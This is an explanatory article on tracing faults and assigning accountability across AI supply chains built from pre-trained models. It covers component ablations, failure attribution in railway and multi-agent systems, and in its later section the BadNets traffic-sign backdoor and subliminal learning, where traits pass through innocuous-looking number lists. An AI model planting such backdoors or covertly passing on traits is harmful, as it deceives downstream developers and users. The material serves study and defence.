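# Tracing Faults and Assigning Accountability in AI Systems Built from Pre-trained Models

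## How AI systems are built from other people's models and data

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems contain models and datasets that their makers got from someone else. A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A company selling a tool for summarising medical consultations, for example, will usually license or download a general-purpose model from another company instead of training one from scratch. It then trains the model further on hospital records and builds an app around it. Each model, dataset or piece of software in such a product is a component. A system's AI supply chain is the network of its components and the people and firms who make them. Upstream means closer to the original data and the first model, and downstream means closer to the finished product and its users.

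*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) traces this division of labour back about two decades. Researchers first began training on shared datasets such as ImageNet, a public set of labelled photographs, instead of collecting all their own data. Then they began adapting one another's models. After 2022, general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT let firms build products without training a powerful model themselves. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of the resulting network, using relationships among about 9,700 organisations extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. The search started from 36 large model developers and could not cover private deals, so the map is densest around the big firms.

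Hopkins and colleagues explain the arrangement using the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. Firm A trains a large language model. Firm B, the app's developer, adapts that model using data from two unrelated hospitals, C and D. Four organisations have contributed to the app, not counting the suppliers of computing power or of Firm A's training text.

Real products are built in much the same way. Fortune (2024) reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool that Nabla built on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. Whisper was known to insert sentences that nobody had spoken, and OpenAI advised against using it in decision-making contexts. Nabla replied that it had trained its own version on 7,000 hours of annotated medical audio, with improvements meant to suppress such insertions.

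Errors in these notes can be small and plausible. *The Third Listener* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes one from a test in which Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial products. In a mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then settled on a wrist brace, and one product's note recorded the thumb splint as applied. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that such mistakes are hard to detect and can lead to medical errors and lawsuits. Suppose the app with four contributors produced the same wrong note.

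### Ways of making one model from another

Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, and it is expensive. A developer trains a model from scratch on a very large, general collection of data. A language model is usually trained to predict the next word of a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output for any input. The result is a base model, which other developers adapt or build on. If the developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, it is called an open-weight model.

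In fine-tuning, a developer continues training an existing model on a new, usually much smaller dataset. Firm B does this with the hospitals' records. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the parameters that pre-training set, and afterwards no particular part of the model holds Hospital C's contribution. Some methods leave those parameters unchanged and train a small add-on instead. Firm B could later detach the add-on, but it still blends the two hospitals' data.

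Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The two models can have different designs and don't have to share any parameters. The student's developer needs only the teacher's outputs, which is one reason distillation can be hard to detect from outside.

Merging combines the parameters of two or more models without further training, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding parameters. Compression reduces a model's size or the computation needed to run it. A developer might round each parameter to fewer digits or delete the parameters that matter least. A compressed model mostly behaves like the original but can behave differently on unusual inputs.

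In chaining, the developer feeds the output of one model into the next without changing either model. For example, a speech recogniser turns a recording into text, and a language model turns the text into a note. An investigator can read the text passed between the models, which isn't possible with fine-tuning or merging. If the transcript contains the clinician's change of mind and the note does not, the fault arose at the second step.

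### The supply chain as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues model this as a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). Each node is a component, and an arrow runs from one component to another if the maker of the second used the first. For the app, let T be the text on which Firm A pre-trained, M the resulting language model, C and D the two hospital datasets, and S the summarising model that Firm B ships. The arrows are T → M, M → S, C → S and D → S. The parents of S are M, C and D. Its ancestors are all the nodes from which a path of arrows leads to it, so they also include T. S is a descendant of all four. A function *h* stands for what a maker did to the parents, so M = *h*<sub>M</sub>(T) and S = *h*<sub>S</sub>(M, C, D).

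The paper uses this notation to define four difficulties. The most serious one for tracing faults is that AI components do not combine modularly. They behave more like the ingredients of a blended soup than like Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined or separated. Formally, a supply chain is non-modular at S if two different sets of operations, (*h*<sub>S</sub>, *h*<sub>M</sub>, …) and (*h*′<sub>S</sub>, *h*′<sub>M</sub>, …), give S exactly the same behaviour. Firm A might have trained M differently and Firm B might have fine-tuned it differently, and the app would still have written the same notes, so nobody can identify the ancestors of S from its behaviour alone. This condition is fairly easy to meet, but it assumes an investigator has only the finished model. Someone who also has M, C and D, and can retrain S without one of them, is much better placed to trace a fault.

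The paper assumes that the maker of a component knows its ancestors only up to *m* steps away, so any interaction further upstream is hidden. Firm B, with *m* = 1, knows M, C and D but not T. Suppose that Hospital C added sample dialogues to its dataset from a public website that is also part of T. There is then an arrow from T to C that Firm B does not know about. The model may be overconfident on material that appears in both T and C, and Firm B has no reason to watch for it.

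Asking upstream firms for information helps less than one might expect. Hopkins and colleagues studied a chain of models in which each maker passes down an explanation of its own model, a linear estimate of how much each input affects the output, and the last maker combines them. They compared the combined explanation with one that a single party with access to every model would compute. For a chain of depth *d*, they proved a bound of roughly this form:

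error at the bottom ≤ *K*<sup>*d*−1</sup> × (error at the top) + a further term that also grows with *d*

where *K* is a constant. The errors can therefore compound exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, agreement between the two kinds of explanation fell as the chain grew longer and as each model had more parents. The theorem assumes that each maker's error is random and independent of the others, and it concerns one kind of explanation, so it gives no forecast for any actual product. It does give a reason to doubt an account of a failure that has passed through several firms, even when each was honest.

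Dispersed control means that no single organisation can change the whole chain. Formally, control is dispersed at S if upstream makers could alter their components such that no change to *h*<sub>S</sub> would restore the old behaviour. For example, Firm A updates M, the app starts to drop retractions, and Firm B cannot get its earlier notes back through any amount of fine-tuning.

Hopkins and colleagues tested how far an upstream choice constrains a downstream developer by training over 10,000 image classifiers to tell water birds from land birds. They trained base models with a penalty for treating pictures differently according to the background, then fine-tuned each model with a separate penalty. Stronger upstream penalties worsened the trade-off between accuracy and fairness that the fine-tuned models could reach, and the upstream choice of penalty mattered more than the downstream choice.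 In their analysis, a downstream developer can undo the upstream constraint, but only by making some other property worse. But they fine-tuned only the last layer of each model, which leaves most of the base model unchanged. The upstream choice would probably constrain a developer less if they retrained every layer.

The remaining difficulty is the feedback loop. If the hospitals file the app's notes in their records, and Firm B fine-tunes next year's version on those records, the arrows run in a circle from S to C and back to S. A false statement about a splint then returns as training data, trusted because it comes from a medical record. Cen and colleagues point out that a cycle has no clear upstream or downstream. If someone has recorded the date of each version, the dates solve part of the problem, because this year's notes can only train a later model.

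### Derivation, causation and accountability

People who ask what went wrong with the splint note may be asking about derivation, causation or accountability. Derivation concerns what the makers built the model from, which here is the list of ancestors T, M, C and D. A provenance record (a document or signed file that states where a component came from and how its makers produced it) can preserve this list. Causation concerns which ancestor, if any, made the difference to this note. Accountability concerns who must explain the error, correct it or pay for the harm.

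The usual approach to causation is a counterfactual test of whether the failure would still have happened had one component been different or absent. The philosopher David Lewis, whose theory is the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), described a cause as something that makes a difference from what would have happened without it. Courts in the English-speaking world use a nearly identical test, the "but-for" test, which the encyclopedia's *Causation in the Law* calls by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause. Firm B could apply it by training S again without Hospital C's data and playing it the same recording. If the note now comes out right, that data made a difference.

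One known gap in the but-for test is that it can miss causes when more than one was sufficient for the error. Suppose that the clerks at both hospitals routinely recorded every treatment a doctor mentioned, including those the doctor then dropped, and that either dataset alone was enough to produce the error. The note would still be wrong if only C or only D were removed, so neither dataset would count as a cause under the but-for test. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and their standard illustration is two hunters who fire at the same moment and each hit the victim fatally. Some legal theorists prefer to ask whether a factor was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Under this test, both hunters and both datasets count as causes. For engineers, this means removing components in combination as well as one at a time.

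Another complication is that a language model often picks its words partly at random, so the same recording can yield a correct note on one run and a wrong one on the next. Lewis allowed for such cases by counting something as a cause if, without it, the chance of the effect would have been much lower. Estimating that chance takes a few hundred reruns instead of one. Firm B also can't simply leave out M, because the app needs a base model. It has to substitute another model, and the result may depend on which one it picks.

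Knowing one of the three answers does not reveal the other two. A complete and accurate list of ancestors would be the same whether the fault came from M, from the hospitals' data or from a cough that drowned out the doctor's correction. Conversely, Firm B might replace M with a rival's model, find that the error disappears, and still know nothing about the text Firm A trained on.

Causing harm is also different from being accountable for it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* states that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer can owe damages for what an employee did, and a building's owner for its collapse, because the law makes them bear the risk. Conversely, someone may cause harm without doing anything the law forbids. Hospital C may have shared accurate records for a legitimate purpose,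 and its data may still have caused the model's error. The clinic that put the wrong note in the patient's file may have to answer to the patient, even though it didn't train any model. And if Firm B pays the patient to settle a claim, the payment doesn't show which dataset was to blame.

Finding the cause of a harm also leaves some questions of accountability open. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) start from the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable duty to explain and justify itself, and the forum can question, judge and perhaps punish it. Somebody therefore has to decide who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The accountable party might be chosen for its wealth or its ability to explain the system, and the forum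 might be a patient, a regulator or a journalist. Cooper and colleagues hold that being at fault for a harm is almost always enough to make someone accountable, but that a party can also be accountable without being at fault.

### The problem of many hands

Finding the responsible person among many contributors was difficult even before machine learning. In a 1996 article on accountability in a computerised society, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this as the problem of many hands. The person at fault and the person who directly causes the harm tend to be different people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains the argument, the programmer or designer may have been careless, but the user's action leads directly to the harm.

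Nissenbaum found many hands at four levels, which she later restated with Cooper and other colleagues. First, no one person makes all the decisions in a company that produces software. Second, separate groups of engineers write separate modules, often relying on outsiders' code. Third, finished programs depend on other programs. Fourth, hardware may fail in ways that look like software errors. The medical app can involve all four, even before we consider where its language model came from.

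Pre-trained models add what Cooper and colleagues call a "recursive turn", because one component of the system was itself built by many people. Firm B's engineers fine-tuned a model built by a large group at Firm A whom they have never met. People can also use a general-purpose model for tasks its makers did not design it for. Cooper and colleagues think Firm A could be partly to blame if it never specified which uses were suitable. Firm B also had to judge whether the model was fit for medical notes.

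David Widder and Dawn Nafus found that engineers saw important ethical responsibilities as belonging to someone else in the supply chain, as summarised in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). Regulators usually expect the organisation at the end of the chain to manage the risks, but it may be unaware of them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several explanations: suppliers keep knowledge to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may come from the interaction of components and appear only in use. In the last case, blame is hard to assign under any scheme, because every supplier could show that its own component worked as described.

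Cooper and colleagues nonetheless hold that tracing such harms is "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". This is compatible with the blended soup of Hopkins and colleagues, because the two claims concern investigators with different access. An investigator who sees only the finished app's behaviour may be unable to identify its ancestors. An engineer who has the components can remove or replace them one at a time and see what changes. This works even for a backdoor, a fault that appears only when a particular trigger is present, if the engineer knows the trigger. In most supply chains, however, nobody has all the components. Firm B can train S again without Hospital C's records, but it cannot leave out part of T and train M again, because only Firm A has T.

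## Which component failed: an image-captioning system and a railway camera system

Tracing a fault is easiest when one team has every component, can run each one separately and can read what passes between them. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) had this access in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, which studied a photo-captioning program already in real-world use. A single model could now do the whole job, but the program's separate stages make it a clear first case.

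The program runs three components in sequence. A visual detector has a vocabulary of 1,000 words and lists those that may apply to the photograph, each with a confidence score. A language model turns the list into 500 candidate captions without access to the photograph. A reranker compares the candidates with the photograph and picks the best match. The team ran the program on 1,000 images and paid online crowd workers to rate each caption from 1 to 5. A majority of raters found the caption satisfactory, meaning a 4 or a 5, for only 57.8% of the images.

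### Repairing one component at a time

To learn which component was worth improving, Nushi and colleagues had workers correct one component's output by hand. They then ran the later components on the corrected output and asked workers to rate the new caption. This let them find out how much a better detector would help without building one. The full set of repairs and ratings cost $1,850.

Each repair imitated an improvement the designers could plausibly make. For the detector, workers looked at the photograph and added objects and activities to the word list or removed them. For the language model, they had access only to the captions, as the model does, and marked those that made no sense or read badly. For the reranker, they looked at the photograph and chose from the reranker's top ten captions.

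| Component repaired | Images with a satisfactory caption | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The gains are relative to the starting figure, so the reranker's increase of 15.8 percentage points is a 27% gain. The designers had expected the detector to matter most.

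This is the counterfactual test of the previous section, run on 1,000 images at once. The reranker acts last, so a person doing its job well can throw out captions that earlier components spoiled. The results therefore don't show that the reranker caused most of the bad captions. A repair to the detector helps the user only if the benefit remains after the language model and the reranker have run. The figures are more useful for deciding where designers should spend their effort, which was the goal, than for finding where each error began. They are also closer to upper limits than forecasts, since no real component would match a panel of careful humans. Even human reranking couldn't help with 19.2% of the images, because most of the rerankers found no good caption among the ten.

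### Entangled components and repairs that backfire

One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the photograph. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model then built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues call this entanglement, meaning that the quality of each component's output depends on the output of earlier components, and the boundaries between their functions are unclear. If correcting any one of the three would have kept the blender out of the caption, all three are causes under the but-for test, which gives no way to divide the blame.

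Entanglement can also hide a cause, as with the two hospitals' datasets discussed earlier. Repairing either of two neighbouring components alone may change nothing, even when repairing both produces a large improvement, so Nushi and colleagues recommend also testing repairs in combination. In their data the effect was small on average. The gains from the three separate repairs add up to 27.5 percentage points, and the joint repair gained 29.1.

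Improving one component's output can make the whole system's output worse, which Nushi and colleagues call a non-monotonic error. In one example, the detector wrongly listed "computer" for a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting the list made the caption less accurate, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a sentence about a person instead.

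The averages show a slight version of the same effect. Correcting only the activities in the detector's lists reduced satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only the objects raised them to 69.1%, slightly more than correcting both objects and activities. The team blames the language model, which could not always fit a correct activity into a sensible sentence and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". Both times, correcting the activities lowered the result by only about ten images in a thousand, so chance variation in the ratings could explain some of the difference. The teddy bear example doesn't depend on averages, though, and it matters when different firms own the components, because a detector's maker could release a version that improves on all its own measures and still breaks a customer's product.

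The method works only if the components have clear boundaries and people can read and correct what passes between them. People can read and correct a list of words, but not the billions of parameters that a fine-tuned model inherits from its base model.

### Dividing the blame in a railway camera system

Paying people to correct outputs is slow, and many systems have no set of right answers to compare with. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) propose a cheaper method that needs neither human corrections nor right answers. They tried it on a camera system for autonomous railway maintenance vehicles, which contains six neural networks. One is an object detector that looks for objects such as signals, crossings and poles. The other five are classifiers that each examine one kind of object more closely. For instance, when the detector finds a speed sign, it calls the classifier that identifies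 the limit.

SETA first runs the system on an ordinary image and records which modules ran and what they produced. It then adds a disturbance such as artificial fog, snow or blur to the image and runs the system again. The software library Chowdhury and D'Souza used offers 15 kinds of disturbance at five strengths.

Next, SETA compares the two runs using rules for each module. Software testers call such rules metamorphic relations. They state how the output should behave when the input changes, without stating the correct output. A classifier has one rule, that its label must stay the same, since fog does not alter the number on a speed sign. The detector has several:

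- It must not report objects that it did not report in the clear image.
- The box around each remaining object must overlap the original box by more than 0.9, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together.
- The labels of the remaining objects must not change.
- It must not call any classifier that it did not call before.

Let *M*<sub>*ij*</sub> be 1 if module *i* obeys its rule *j* and 0 if it does not. The module's score is the product of these values, and the system's score is the product of the module scores:

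*S*<sub>*i*</sub> = *M*<sub>*i*1</sub> × *M*<sub>*i*2</sub> × …  and  *S* = *S*<sub>0</sub> × *S*<sub>1</sub> × … × *S*<sub>5</sub>

A single broken rule anywhere makes *S* equal to 0, and SETA counts the run as a failure. Over all images and disturbances, it then computes each module's failure contribution, FC, and turns the contributions into shares, α:

FC<sub>*i*</sub> = (failed runs in which *S*<sub>*i*</sub> = 0) / (all failed runs)

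α<sub>*i*</sub> = FC<sub>*i*</sub> / (FC<sub>0</sub> + FC<sub>1</sub> + … + FC<sub>5</sub>)

Suppose that 100 runs fail, and that the detector breaks a rule in 80 of them and the speed-sign classifier in 40. Their contributions are 0.8 and 0.4, so their shares of the blame are two thirds and one third. Even if all 40 of the classifier's violations happened because the detector had drawn its box in the wrong place, the classifier would still be assigned a third of the blame. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the attribution is correlational, and warn that the recorded runs capture observed dependencies between modules rather than causal ones.

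Their results for the railway system include these:

| Disturbance | Object detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Motion blur | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 |

The published table covers three of the six modules, because the test images never triggered the other three classifiers, whose shares stayed at 0. Under the formula, the remaining shares should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.85 for fog, 1.05 for brightness and about 0.10 for impulse noise. Elsewhere the paper describes the same table as showing each model's erroneous predictions, so the numbers may be closer to error rates than to shares of blame. The ranking is more dependable than the values, since the detector comes first and the main-signal classifier last under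 all ten disturbances in the table, although the detector also has more rules it can break than a classifier.

The detector's listed rules forbid new objects but not missing ones, which is a serious gap for a railway operator. Suppose that fog hides a speed sign and the detector stops reporting it. The detector has failed to detect the sign but has broken none of its rules. If the run counts as a failure, the published algorithm adds a mismatch to the speed-sign classifier's count, because the classifier ran on the clear image and not on the foggy one. The algorithm therefore attributes the detector's error to the classifier, which never received the sign.

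A classifier can also satisfy its stability rule and still be inaccurate, for example by reading a 60 sign as 80 in both clear weather and fog.

Chowdhury and D'Souza tested SETA's accuracy estimates on three image classifiers that work side by side. The estimates came within two percentage points of the measured figures. SETA rated a custom-built network as the weakest, at an estimated 81.3%, but VGG16 was slightly weaker, with a measured accuracy of 79.8% against the custom network's 80.0%. The margin is tiny, but SETA's estimates are evidently too coarse to separate components of similar quality. The three classifiers also do not feed one another, so the test does not show how well SETA traces an error through a chain of components.

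A repair in the style of Nushi and colleagues could settle some of these doubts. An engineer could run the speed-sign classifier on the foggy image, using the box the detector drew on the clear image, and check whether the label is correct. If it is, the fault was in the original box. Chowdhury and D'Souza list interventions of this general kind as future work.

### Explanations passed from firm to firm

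Both methods need somebody who can run the whole system. When separate firms own the parts, an investigator may have only each firm's account of its own model. As the previous section described, Hopkins and colleagues found that these accounts become less faithful as the chain gets longer and wider. Their example is a hiring tool in which outside services process an applicant's CV and recommendation letters, and the employer's model scores the results. A rejected applicant then asks what counted against them.

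Each firm explains its model by making many small changes to the inputs, observing the output, and fitting a straight-line approximation, which gives one weight per input. The last firm uses the chain rule from calculus to combine its weights with those it received from upstream. The simulations ran 50 trials, each with 100 artificial applicants who had 12 features apiece. Each explanation used 50 or 100 small changes to the inputs. Hopkins and colleagues present the loss of fidelity as curves.

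An applicant could change whatever the explanation lists until the decision flips. This route was consistently longer with the assembled explanation than with one computed with access to every model.

The error comes from small mistakes that multiply across firms. Suppose five firms' models all pass their inputs on unchanged, so the true explanation gives every input equal weight. Each firm estimates its weights from a limited sample and gets them slightly wrong. If all five overstate one input by 10% and understate another by 10%, the combined explanation gives the first input about 2.7 times the weight of the second (1.1<sup>5</sup> divided by 0.9<sup>5</sup>). This is a bad case, because random errors will often partly cancel.

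The last firm could avoid the problem by querying the upstream models directly. But each explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, and Hopkins and colleagues expect the cost to deter most firms. Alternatively, a regulator could demand more accurate explanations from upstream firms as the chain gets longer.

### Failures among language-model agents

Many newer systems are teams of agents. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, searching the web, running code or handing work to another agent. Each step leaves a readable log, much like the word lists in the captioning program. But the order of the steps isn't fixed, and an early mistake may cause no visible problem until much later.

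Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a language model can find the fault by reading the log. It contains 184 failed runs, annotated with the agent responsible and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in which the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, but another overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the team answered five instead of six at step 19. The decisive error was at step 16, although the wrong answer first appeared at step 19.

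DeFA, a method by Deng and colleagues, first maps which steps used the output of which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects through the map, and has a language model choose the decisive one. With the best of three language models, DeFA identified the right agent in 72.3% of the runs and the exact step in 52.7%. With the same model, the strongest of seven rival methods found the step in 43.5% of runs, and asking the model to read the log once found it in 17.9%.

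Results depend heavily on the logs. *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for the part of Who&When that comes from hand-crafted agent teams. Five large 2026 models without special tools found the exact step in 3% to 12% of those runs. The best system in the comparison, a small model that Su and colleagues trained together with the software around it, reached 29.3%. Deng and colleagues' 52.7% combines both parts of the benchmark, so it doesn't show accuracy on these harder runs.

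A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, creates failures with a known cause, so it doesn't rely on annotators' judgement. It replays successful runs up to a chosen step and inserts a single error in each. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark includes only the insertions that turned success into failure, which left 12,326 failed runs. On 300 of these, DeFA found the agent at fault in 85.4% of the runs to which that measure applied, and the exact step in 80.3%. The accuracy of a single reading of the log also rose, from 17.9% to 69.7%.

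The newer benchmark may be so much easier because an inserted error stands out more than one an agent makes by itself. The older benchmark may also mark defensible answers as wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) supports the second explanation. Failures among agents often have several plausible causes, but most benchmarks accept only one, and the paper attributes much of the models' apparent weakness to this. If that is right, some of the disagreement over which agent failed exists because the causes really are entangled, and better log analysis would not remove it.

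Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue against relying on logs at all, because investigators cannot tell from a finished log whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They want investigators to restore the system to the moment before the suspected error, change only that error, and let the agent continue. They cite an experiment of this type in which coding agents worked on a series of bugs in one program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the experimenters restored a correct version of the program before each one, and 36.5% when the agents had to build on their own earlier work.

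Restoring the earlier moment accurately can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then resumed from each saved state with a fixed script in place of a language model. Five copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. None of the differences changed the final grade, so checking only the final results would have missed the problem.

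An engineer who corrected one step and resumed from such a state could credit the correction for a difference caused by a tool failing at a different moment. When the language model runs on another company's servers, exact replay may be impossible. In that case, the engineer has to compare failure rates over many reruns, as with the splint note.

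## Hidden faults passed from a parent model to its descendants

A fine-tuned model keeps much of what its parent learned, which may include faults that its new owner has never seen. Fine-tuning leaves no word lists or logs to check for them.

### A road-sign model with a planted fault

In an early demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) played both the supplier of a base model and the customer who reuses it. As the supplier, they trained a detector on a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, divided into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They added copies of some images to the dataset, each with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on the sign and a wrong label. The resulting backdoored detector correctly classified 86.4% of ordinary signs, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered copies, but only 1.3% of signs with the square.

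Acting as the customer, they adapted this detector to Swedish signs, which fall into five classes. They kept the early layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. For comparison, they did the same with the clean US detector.

| Parent of the Swedish model | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the square |
|---|---|---|
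| Honest US detector | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Faulty US detector | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The trigger square lowered the accuracy of the faulty parent's descendant by 13.3 percentage points and that of the clean parent's descendant by 2.5. Both descendants had the same Swedish training images, so the difference must come from the parent. This is a counterfactual test, but a real customer could run it only with a clean version of the base model and some knowledge of the trigger.

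Ordinary testing missed the fault because developers test on images like those they expect in use, and none of those had a yellow square. On such images, the faulty model's descendant was slightly more accurate than the fault-free model's, so a customer choosing on accuracy would have picked the one with the fault.

Gu and colleagues also located the fault. Three groups of neurons in the last of the early layers became active only when the square was present. The customer had kept that layer, and the same neurons responded to the square on Swedish signs. When the team amplified these neurons twentyfold, accuracy on signs with the square fell to 45.1%, though accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3%. The experiment does not show whether the fault would survive if the customer retrained every layer.

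If drivers reported that the Swedish model misread signs with stickers on them, its developer would probably suspect the Swedish images first, but those images would not explain the errors. The download page would not have helped much either. The team examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained models, and found 22 entries without a hash, a short code computed from a file that lets users check that they have received the right one. One popular model's hash did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. Even a matching hash would not have revealed the fault in the sign detector, because it shows only that the file is the one the supplier published.

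An upstream choice can also constrain descendants when nobody has planted anything. The water-bird experiment of Hopkins and colleagues, described earlier, is an example, and their theory shows how the constraint works. They treat fine-tuning as learning a set of weights **r** that combine the base model's features. Let ε<sub>p</sub> measure how far the base model's output depends on a sensitive attribute, such as the background of the photograph, and ε<sub>v</sub> how far the fine-tuned model's output does. Let η<sub>v</sub> measure the fine-tuned model's dependence on some other attribute that its own developer wants to suppress. Then

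(ε<sub>v</sub> / ε<sub>p</sub>) × *C*<sub>5</sub> ≤ ‖**r**‖ ≤ η<sub>v</sub> × *C*<sub>6</sub>

where ‖**r**‖ is the overall size of the weights and the two *C*s depend on the models and the kinds of constraint. A developer who undoes the upstream constraint raises ε<sub>v</sub>, which requires larger weights. A developer who enforces a constraint of their own lowers η<sub>v</sub>, which allows only smaller ones. Wanting both may leave little room for accuracy. In the experiments, a downstream developer gained no consistent advantage from using the same definition of fairness as the upstream one. Someone who measured only accuracy, or only fairness, could miss the parent's influence, because it shows in the trade-off between the two.

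### Traits that travel in unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that in distillation, a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. The student's developer may therefore not catch the trait by inspecting the teacher's outputs before training on them.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as owls. They had it continue lists of random numbers, discarded every reply that was not a properly formatted list, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists and asked it for its favourite animal. They trained a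 control student on lists from a copy that never had the instruction.

The reproduction confirmed the original finding for animals, and some other preferences passed on even more strongly. After training on lists from a teacher told to favour Donald Trump, Alibaba's Qwen model named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that Qwen's rate of mentioning wolves could rise from 8.9% to 50.4%.

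Cloud and colleagues also offered a proof for a teacher and a student that start from the same parameters. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. For any input *x*, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*(*x*)Δ, where *J*(*x*) is the matrix of how much each parameter affects each output. A training step that pulls the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's parameters by a multiple of *J*(*x*)<sup>T</sup>*J*(*x*)Δ. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's own change, multiply the two together:

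Δ<sup>T</sup> *J*(*x*)<sup>T</sup>*J*(*x*) Δ = ‖*J*(*x*)Δ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so for any input, including a list of numbers, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's direction. A student with different starting parameters has a different *J*, and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step, so it cannot be used to predict how much training would make a trait noticeable.

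### What an inspector of the data would find

A person reading the lists would see only numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a teacher model with a preference for pandas from the control lists. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same numbers, such as 123 and 678, were common in both sets.

The signal must still be somewhere in the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier work traced most of it to a few positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. An inspector who doesn't know which traits to compare has no obvious way to find those positions. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the effect.

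In smaller models, the frequencies of the numbers in a teacher's lists can be enough to pass on part of its bias. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, a family of small research models, and 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. An inspector who also had lists from an unbiased copy of the teacher might therefore detect some biased teachers by counting the numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes newer methods that pick out the subliminal part of an otherwise harmless dataset. Specialised tools can therefore sometimes detect these signals, even though a human reader cannot. To find out who made the data, an investigator would still need a record or information from the supplier.

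### Limits of subliminal learning

Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, and they don't know why. In Qwen, some preferences reversed, with students less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers that preferred those animals. The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. The training could also damage the student more generally. About 99% of Qwen's answers about animals were valid before the training and about 50% afterwards.

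Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. Their student model mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the same standing instruction it had in training, a line telling it that it was Qwen, but only 12.9% of the time without that line. The effect also depended on the size of the add-on that the researchers trained in place of the model's own parameters, and it vanished when they retrained the whole model. Tang and colleagues later contradicted this last finding by obtaining the effect in a small model with all its parameters retrained. The dependence on the standing instruction matters more for accountability, because a product team that tests a model under one instruction and ships it under another could miss an inherited trait.

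Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student really need a common base model. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, and by how much it exceeded its matched control in those runs:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
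| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
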